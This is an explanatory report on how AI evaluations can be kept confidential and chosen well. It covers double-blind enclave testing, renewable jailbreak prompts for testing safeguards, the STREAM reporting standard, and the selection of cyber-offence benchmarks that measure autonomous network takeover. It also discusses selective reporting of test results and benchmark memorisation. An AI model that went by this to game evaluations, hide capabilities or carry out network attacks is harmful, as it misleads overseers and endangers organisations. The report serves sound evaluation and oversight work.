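For closed models, somebody has usually had to give something up. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, describe the choice: either the evaluator hands over its questions, or the developer hands over the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods are especially poor at protecting evaluators. (Downloadable models are simpler, because evaluators can run them on their own computers. When the US Center looked for companies to run such models for it, it specified that they should not keep the test data, as Hansen, in *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews*, reports.)

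Double-blind testing uses a secure enclave, a sealed-off computing environment whose memory the hardware encrypts so that even the computer's owner can't read it. Trask and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. One side starts the enclave. That side can switch it off but has no other special powers over it.
2. The enclave produces a hash of all its software, signed with a key that depends on secrets built into the chip. Each side compares this with the hash it expects, to make sure that nobody has swapped the software.
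3. The developer uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the questions, both in encrypted form.
4. Each side reviews the other's code. Either may black out secret parts, as long as a program confirms that those parts use only approved functions that can't send data out.
5. If both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whoever they agreed should receive them.

In the 2026 pilot, the non-profit AVERI tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on prompts from the safety benchmark AILuminate that no model had processed before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the same model on its own private prompts. OpenMined, the non-profit that supplied the software, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the answers.

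An earlier trial by Anthropic and the UK institute used GPT-2, an old public model, and public biology questions, so neither side risked exposing confidential material. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that the test took less than two hours after setup. Trask and colleagues say legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing.

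The Google pilot didn't fully meet its design. Rebuilding the model from open-source parts would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI accepted some code it couldn't inspect. Google's services also signed and verified the report on the enclave's software. AVERI therefore had to trust Google, whose model it was testing, more than the design intends. The US Center has had its own research agreement with OpenMined since 2026. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* describes the agreement as covering tests whose data, models or benchmarks must stay confidential.

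Even a perfect enclave protects the evaluator and the developer only from each other. The public still can't see the questions, so errors in the answer key could go unnoticed. But the evaluator could reuse the questions on next year's model, or on another company's, without revealing them, which would make private tests much more practical for monitors.

### Renewing the questions and fixing everything else

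A test can be public and still fresh if its makers can easily replace the questions. Zhang and colleagues designed Jailbreak Distillation, their method for generating prompts that test safeguards, to allow this. The makers can produce a new version by adding attack programs or models to try the prompts on, or by rerunning the process with different random choices. Every model gets the same prompts within a version, which is fairer than having an attack program write different prompts for each model.

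A model may score better on a new version of the test only because the prompts are weaker, so the makers need to run both versions on some of the same models, as with any replacement test. Unless the prompts are hazardous, the makers can also publish each version when they retire it so that outsiders can look for errors. Making new versions is practical for jailbreak tests because programs can write the jailbreaks, but virologists still have to write new virology questions.

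Whether or not the questions change, other people can repeat a test only if they know exactly what was used besides the questions. Evaluators should lock the versions of the grading model, its instructions, the tools and the practice environment. In the earlier example, an AI judge gave a safety rate of 54% when the true rate was 40%. If the judge's developer updates it so that it wrongly passes 10% of unsafe transcripts instead of 30%, the measured rate will drop to 42%, although the agent's behaviour hasn't changed.

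Evaluators can avoid this by using a downloadable model as the judge and keeping a copy that its developer can't alter or withdraw. They can also publish a hash of the practice environment so that another team can confirm its copy is identical. However, any faults in the saved judge will remain. When evaluators replace it, they should grade the same saved answers with both judges and publish both scores.

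### Describing a test without showing it

When outsiders can't run a test, a developer can still describe how it works. McCaslin and colleagues propose a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks called STREAM, which they developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

| Group | What the developer should report |
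|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The threat model, the scores that would rule a danger in or out, and an example question |
| Construction and grading | The number and type of questions, how graders marked them, and checks on the grading |
| Elicitation | The model version, active safeguards, prompting and tools |
| Performance | Typical or best scores, uncertainty, and results under other conditions |
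| Baseline | Human scores, or another comparison and the reason for using it |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, the evidence that would have changed it, forecasts, time for review before release, and disagreements |

Under STREAM, a developer may leave hazardous details out of its report if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and includes a statement from that body. STREAM covers only how a test is reported, so a badly designed test could meet every criterion. Even with a very detailed report, others may be unable to replicate a result if the questions or the model version are private.

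Reed and colleagues, who all worked on STREAM, compared it with OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies had published these reports in spring 2025, before STREAM came out. In the researchers' count of 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report and another eight were partly met. No report came close to meeting that many for a single test. Google's report, for example, at least partly met no more than 5 of the 19 applicable criteria for any one test.

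The companies often left out details that their competitors had included. All three used versions of the VCT, but Google was the only one to give confidence intervals and the only one to leave out human scores. When the researchers added expert scores to Google's six results, Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead of the experts on three tests and may have been level on the others, though the experts had taken the harder version of the VCT. Google had compared the model only with earlier Google models, so readers could see that it had improved but not that it had reached expert level.

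None of the three reports met the other seven criteria. Among other things, they lacked example questions, full details of elicitation, and an account of which results would have led the developer to a different conclusion. Anthropic described a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons, but readers couldn't tell whether it required planning or only recall of facts. One example question with the dangerous details blacked out would have helped, with little risk of contamination. With 33 questions, a score of 50% also has a margin of error of about 17 points. Reed and colleagues chose companies that were already among the most open, and the findings may not describe current reports.

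### What outside assessors need

The value of a third party's statement depends on who made it and what they could check. The Frontier Model Forum lists five features of effective outside assessments: independent judgement, technical rigour, a clear method, expertise in the risk, and recommendations that the developer can act on. It adds that few organisations can do this work securely and to a high standard, and that outside assessments don't replace a developer's own.

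An assessor could meet all five conditions and still be unable to tell the public what it found. Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the AI company's consent. Reuters also reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that in early October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators working inside the companies could publish. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

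NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between companies and their evaluators. A published evaluation should therefore disclose who chose the evaluator, who approved the text, and whether anyone removed a finding relevant to risk.

### Which method answers which reason for secrecy

| Method | Contamination | Hazardous content | Commercial or state secrets |
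|---|---|---|---|
| Partial release | Protects the private part | Works if the released part is harmless | Little help |
| Hashed answers | Hides answers but not questions | Works if the questions are harmless | Little help |
| Third-party custody | Strong protection | Strong protection with a secure custodian | Requires trust in the custodian |
| Double-blind testing | Strong protection | Keeps questions from the developer | Protects the model and the questions |
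| Renewable questions | Limits the damage from leaks | Little help | Little help |
| Method disclosure | Reveals at most a few questions | Works if a third party checks the rest | Works if a third party checks the rest |

Two scores are comparable only if their graders and environments match, so locking the versions of both makes every other method more useful, although it doesn't protect any secrets.

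If contamination is the only worry, the best choice is usually to release part of the test and use renewable questions, because outsiders can still look for errors. Hazardous questions need a custodian with its own experts, who can rerun the test and correct the answer key without publishing it. For commercial secrets, double-blind testing is the most promising method if evaluators can inspect the code and verify the enclave without relying on the developer. A government with classified questions can publish its criteria and have a second agency with security clearance rerun the test.

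## How is a benchmark set put together for one domain, and how much does the choice matter?

The right tests for cyber offence depend on the decision they are meant to inform. Suppose an independent monitor compares models from 15 developers every quarter, while one of those developers has to decide whether to release a new model. The monitor needs tests that it can run itself on about 30 models and that spread out their scores enough to rank them. The developer needs to know whether its model has crossed a danger threshold, which doesn't require a ranking.

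The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) finds that member companies usually set that threshold either where a model significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks or where it can carry out whole attacks by itself. The release decision in this example uses the second threshold and depends on whether the model can take over a well-protected company network without human help. The Forum notes that companies don't agree on what counts as good protection, so the developer also has to write down which defences the network should have.

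### The candidates

The evaluators start with five well-known tests, including WMDP's multiple-choice questions on computer security and Cybench's 40 capture-the-flag tasks. The Forum classes the CyberSecEval 2 collection as both a capability benchmark and a safeguard benchmark, so an evaluator has to separate its parts. Only the part in which models exploit software flaws is relevant here.

CyberGym uses 1,507 flaws that programmers have already fixed in real software. The model reads a description of a flaw and writes code to make the program crash. To confirm that the model used the right flaw, the benchmark counts a crash only if the same code does not crash the repaired version. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw, which limits scores to about 95% in practice. Epoch AI suspects that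 models have even less room to improve, because the instructions don't make clear that a crash from a different flaw won't count.

The fifth candidate is The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network. The network has about 20 computers in four sections, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. A model has to complete 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to do the same. AISI reports how many steps a model completes on average and how often it completes all 32.

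| Benchmark | Scoring | Released | Room at the top | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, computer security part | Share of questions right | 2024 | 12 points in late 2025 | Anyone |
| CyberSecEval 2, exploitation part | Automatic checks | 2024 | 8 points in late 2025 | Anyone |
| Cybench | Share of tasks solved | 2024 | None | Anyone with a secure test environment |
| CyberGym | Share of flaws reproduced | 2025 | At most 12 points above Claude Mythos Preview | Anyone with a secure test environment |
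| The Last Ones | Steps completed and full takeovers | Not public; results from April 2026 | Little for the newest models | AISI |

### Applying the criteria in order

**Relevance.** An evaluator should first drop any test that isn't relevant to the attack. This rules out CTI-REALM, a Microsoft benchmark in which models write rules for detecting intruders, because it measures defence. It also rules out the refusal tests in CyberSecEval 2, because both decisions here concern what a model can do. The WMDP questions are barely relevant enough to keep at this stage, because a model that can explain a flaw may be unable to exploit it, and an attacker can look up many of the facts.

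**Testability.** The monitor can't run The Last Ones, so it has to drop that benchmark. The developer can keep it by asking AISI to test the model, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done.

CyberGym is affordable for both. At the leaderboard's limit of $2 per flaw, running all 1,507 tasks on 30 models would cost up to $90,420 a quarter. Running the same random sample of 300 tasks on every model would cost up to $18,000. The margin of error for a model that solves half the tasks would grow from about 2.5 points to 6, which is still small enough to tell many of these models apart.

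**Resolution near the threshold.** A test is useful only if its score can change the decision, so the monitor needs tests that can tell the 15 developers' models apart. Claude Opus 4.7 solves 96% of Cybench's tasks at the first attempt, according to the Future of Life Institute. Downloadable models aren't far behind. The Decoder reports that GLM-5.2 matched a leading model from four months earlier on AISI's narrower hacking tasks. The monitor should therefore drop Cybench, the WMDP questions and CyberSecEval 2. CyberGym still separates models, with GLM-5 scoring 43%, Claude Opus 4.6 74% by Epoch AI's updated figure, and Mythos Preview 83%.

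None of the four public tests can settle the release decision, because a model that scores high on any of them could be on either side of the threshold. The Last Ones is also too easy to settle it, because its network is weakly defended. But it can help clear a weaker model, since a model that gets stuck early in every attempt is unlikely to take over a better-protected network.

The set needs **variety**, but only one candidate benchmark is left for each decision, so the evaluators have to go back and look for more.

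Epoch AI's list of cyber benchmarks includes ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can use each of 898 real flaws to run its own code on the target. This is harder than causing a crash and more useful to an attacker. ExploitGym estimates that only 60% to 70% of the flaws allow this, so a model that succeeds on 400 scores 45% but has solved about 69% of those that can be solved (400 out of 584, using Epoch's ceiling of 65%). The monitor can add ExploitGym if it can get access, but it will also have to check the AI judge that decides whether the model used the right flaw.

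The developer can add two harder tests. Zero Energy is a newer AISI network with stronger security and no planted way in. In FrontierCyber, from the testing company Irregular, models try to break into real software and hardware, and some challenges may require finding a flaw that nobody knows about. Nearly every company in the Forum treats finding such flaws as a warning sign, but in June 2026 Epoch AI found no public benchmark that measured this and still had room for models to improve.

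The ratings in the table below run from 0 (fails) to 3 (strong). They are all the author's judgement, and another evaluator could reasonably give different ones.

| Benchmark | Relevance (judged) | Ease for monitor (judged) | Ease for developer (judged) | Resolution across 15 developers (judged) | Resolution near release threshold (judged) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, computer security part | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
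| CyberSecEval 2, exploitation part | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Cybench | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| CyberGym | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| ExploitGym | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| The Last Ones | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Zero Energy | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| FrontierCyber | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

If a single 0 eliminates a test, the monitor is left with CyberGym and ExploitGym. The developer is left with ExploitGym and the three tests below it, but can drop ExploitGym because FrontierCyber covers similar skills under more realistic conditions.

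| | Quarterly comparison | Release decision |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | CyberGym (the same 300 tasks each time) and ExploitGym | The Last Ones as a first screen, then Zero Energy and FrontierCyber |
| Who runs them | The monitor | AISI and Irregular |
| Main gaps | Attacks on whole networks; unknown flaws | Networks with active defenders; help given to novices |
| Review (judged) | Every quarter, or when a model reaches 90% of a test's practical ceiling | Before each release |

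Mythos Preview has reached 87% of CyberGym's practical ceiling, so the monitor should be looking for a replacement now. Models can max out a new test within about three months. In June 2026, Epoch AI counted ExploitBench, which covers flaws in a browser component, among the newer tests with room for higher scores. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on it, according to a blog post by Alex Goryachev.

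### What to record

The evaluator should record the version of each test, its settings, and the exact version of the model. Epoch AI shows why. OpenAI changed the setup of its capture-the-flag test between o3 and GPT-5, so Epoch had to treat the two sets of results as different benchmarks. Also, an early version of Mythos Preview was about as good at hacking as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but the version Anthropic gave to outside companies was much better. People who compared GPT-5.5 with "Mythos Preview" could therefore reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake.

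### Elimination or a weighted sum?

Instead of eliminating tests, an evaluator could add up their ratings and choose those with the highest totals. Suppose a developer short of staff gives ease twice as much weight as the other criteria. For the release decision, two of the totals are:

- Cybench: 2 + (2 × 3) + 0 = 8
- Zero Energy: 3 + (2 × 1) + 2 = 7

The developer would choose Cybench, although leading models solve nearly all of it and the result can no longer affect the decision. With equal weights, Zero Energy would score higher, 6 to 5. No experiment can establish the right weights, so the developer could choose a useless test because of an arbitrary number. Elimination rules out Cybench with either set of weights, because being easy to run doesn't make up for giving no information.

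Under elimination, a small change in one rating can remove an excellent test. If AISI has no time to test the model before its planned release, Zero Energy's rating for ease drops from 1 to 0, and strict elimination would remove the best test of a network attack. The developer should then delay the release instead of dropping the test.

A sensible compromise is to eliminate tests with a flaw that nothing can make up for, such as models already scoring near the maximum, and then use a weighted sum to choose among the rest. If slightly adjusting the weights changes the choice, the tests are probably about equally good, and the evaluator can pick the one that adds more variety to the set.

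### What different tests showed about the same models

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. It also finished all 32 steps of The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. It was the first model to finish, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

Either result would be hard to predict from the other. If every step were as hard as an expert task and the model had only one try at each, its chance of completing all 32 would be 0.73³², or about 1 in 24,000. The model did far better, presumably because many steps are easier and it can try again when something fails.

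A small improvement on each step can also make a long attack much more likely to succeed. If the steps were independent, a model would need an average success rate of about 96.3% per step to finish 30% of the time, and 98.4% to finish 60% of the time. A test of single steps could easily miss that two-point difference.

A later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, while GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. AISI reports that on the six longest tasks in its narrower test, Mythos Preview solved all six every time and GPT-5.5 solved five every time, even with a tight limit on how much text each model could process. Judged on those six tasks alone, the models would have looked almost equally capable.

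Ten attempts are too few to show that one model was more likely to finish than the other. If the two were equally likely, a gap of at least 6 to 3 in either direction would still occur about 37% of the time. Epoch AI provides stronger evidence. It combined about 15 cyber benchmarks into one index and estimates that the later Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the previous trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 was 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Much of Mythos Preview's lead over the trend came from a few tests, including ExploitGym and AISI's networks, so an index without them would have shown a smaller lead.

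A model's failure in a simulated attack can also be misleading. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested never finished Cooling Tower, a simulation focused on industrial control systems. It got stuck on the ordinary office computers, so the result was little evidence of how well it could attack industrial equipment. The later version finished it in 3 of 10 attempts.

By late 2026, The Last Ones had the same problem as the tests it was meant to improve on. An evaluator using it alone would have seen little difference between models that were on opposite sides of an important threshold. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol came close to completing it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, a better-protected network, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run.

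Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found a large difference between Sol and GPT-6 Astra as well, but not such a complete one:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

A developer could truthfully report that neither model solved a single elite challenge, and readers might conclude that Astra was no more dangerous than Sol. The easy challenges give the opposite impression. (Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so the labels may not be a good guide to what a model finds difficult.)

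Zero Energy is also an imperfect test of the release threshold. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no people or AI systems were defending the network, and one standard Windows protection was disabled for technical reasons. A mistake in the router's settings also let the model reach internal computers without first breaking into the outer ones. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautions that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the Centre also says the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

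A typical successful run of the test cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra, so ten runs would cost a few thousand dollars at most. The difficult part is building a realistic network, which AISI did with a security company. Adding defenders will make the network harder to build, but AISI plans to add them. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends this because capture-the-flag tests may be close to saturation.

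The choice of test can also affect policy. AISI's comparison of downloadable and closed models measures how long defenders have before anyone can download a model that hacks as well as today's best. The Decoder reports that the gap between the two kinds of model was four to five months on single tasks and about seven months on simulated networks. A government that relied on the first figure would think it had about a third less time to prepare than one that relied on the second.

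In *CyScenarioBench*, Irregular argues more generally for testing whole attacks. It observes that models often do well on separate tasks but fail to combine them, and concludes that testing only separate tasks underestimates the risk. The observation seems to support the opposite conclusion, because if a model can do each step but not the whole attack, its scores on the steps make it look more dangerous than it is. Testing whole attacks is still worthwhile, because an evaluator needs to know when models become able to combine the steps.

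### Every developer reports different tests

The Future of Life Institute compared the tests that nine developers had reported by June 2026. The table lists their cyber tests.

| Developer and model | Cyber tests reported |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | 35 Cybench tasks, CyberGym, attacks on the Firefox browser, a network attack run by AISI |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Its own capture-the-flag tasks, 34 of CVE-Bench's 40 tasks, 15 simulated networks, a search for flaws in widely used software, and tests by Irregular and two governments |
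| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Two versions of a "key skills" test, and tests by outside evaluators |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Knowledge questions, capture-the-flag tasks, more realistic challenges, social engineering, refusals |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | WMDP's computer security questions and Cybench |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | CyberGym, but not as part of a risk assessment |
| DeepSeek V4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max and Mistral Large 3 | None |

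The five companies that assessed cyber risk have no named test in common. The Frontier Model Forum found a similar pattern in a partial list of nine public benchmarks that its members cite. Only two of the nine, Cybench and SWE-bench Verified, were cited by more than one company, and SWE-bench Verified tests ordinary programming.

Some companies have improved their tests since the Future of Life Institute's earlier comparison in 2025. OpenAI went from 5 simulated networks to 15. Google DeepMind replaced a set of eight "key skills" challenges with 50, then added a harder set that simulates whole attacks. Meta had given almost no details for Llama 4 but described its methods for Muse Spark. xAI reported the same two tests both times.

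Even when companies use similar tests, they may count success differently. OpenAI counted a capture-the-flag task as solved if the model succeeded within 12 attempts, while Anthropic's CyberGym score used one attempt. A model with an independent 30% chance of solving a task on each attempt would score about 30% with one attempt and 99% with 12, so readers can't compare the two companies' figures.

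Irregular's private CyScenarioBench shows that companies could share a demanding test. Epoch AI confirmed with Irregular that scores on the test are comparable between developers, and lists 0% for Gemini 3 Pro and Muse Spark, 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 36.7% for Claude Mythos 5. Google's report describes the test only as a third-party benchmark, so most readers would not have known they could compare the scores.

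### When a developer chooses the tests that suit it

A developer that chooses its own tests can make a model look safer without reporting anything false. It can leave out a test on which the model did alarmingly well, or add one so difficult that every model fails. The Institute's comparison doesn't show that any company has done this, and there are innocent explanations for the differences. Anthropic, for example, said that its newest models had nearly saturated most capture-the-flag tests and that it was looking for new ones. But outsiders can't tell whether a developer chose its tests for innocent or self-serving reasons.

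Selective reporting can have a large effect. Suppose a developer runs eight tests, and a model's scores vary around its true level with a standard deviation of 10 points because it suits some tests better than others. If the developer reports only the four lowest scores, their average will be about 7 points too low. If the developer ran more tests and still reported only the lowest four, the bias would be larger.

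The best remedy is for developers to commit to a set before anyone knows the results. They would publish the tests, their versions, the number of attempts and the scores that would count as crossing the threshold, and later report every result. If some of this has to stay secret, they could give the full plan to an outside body, or publish a hash of it so that nobody can change it unnoticed. Developers could still add tests later if they labelled them as additions.

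The timing matters because developers test models during training. A benchmark set announced a week before release isn't fixed in advance if the company has already seen scores from earlier versions. The company should commit to the set before the main training run, or let someone else choose it.

Tests in a fixed set can also stop working, so the plan could name a reserve for each one and state when to switch, such as when a model reaches 90% of the practical ceiling. If the developer discovers a broken test, it could exclude that test from the decision but still publish the score and explain the fault. Similarly, the Future of Life Institute kept all 35 indicators from the previous edition of its index of companies and added two, so readers can tell a change in a company's practices from a change in the questions.

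Announcing the tests early gives developers time to train for them, and known software flaws are especially easy to prepare for. *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post by noze, reports that the model's score on one benchmark fell from 100% to 39% in a version without historical flaws. Memorisation could explain part of the drop, though the new flaws may just have been harder. To reduce this problem, a developer can announce the type of test and the scoring rule in advance while an outside evaluator keeps the targets secret until the test begins.
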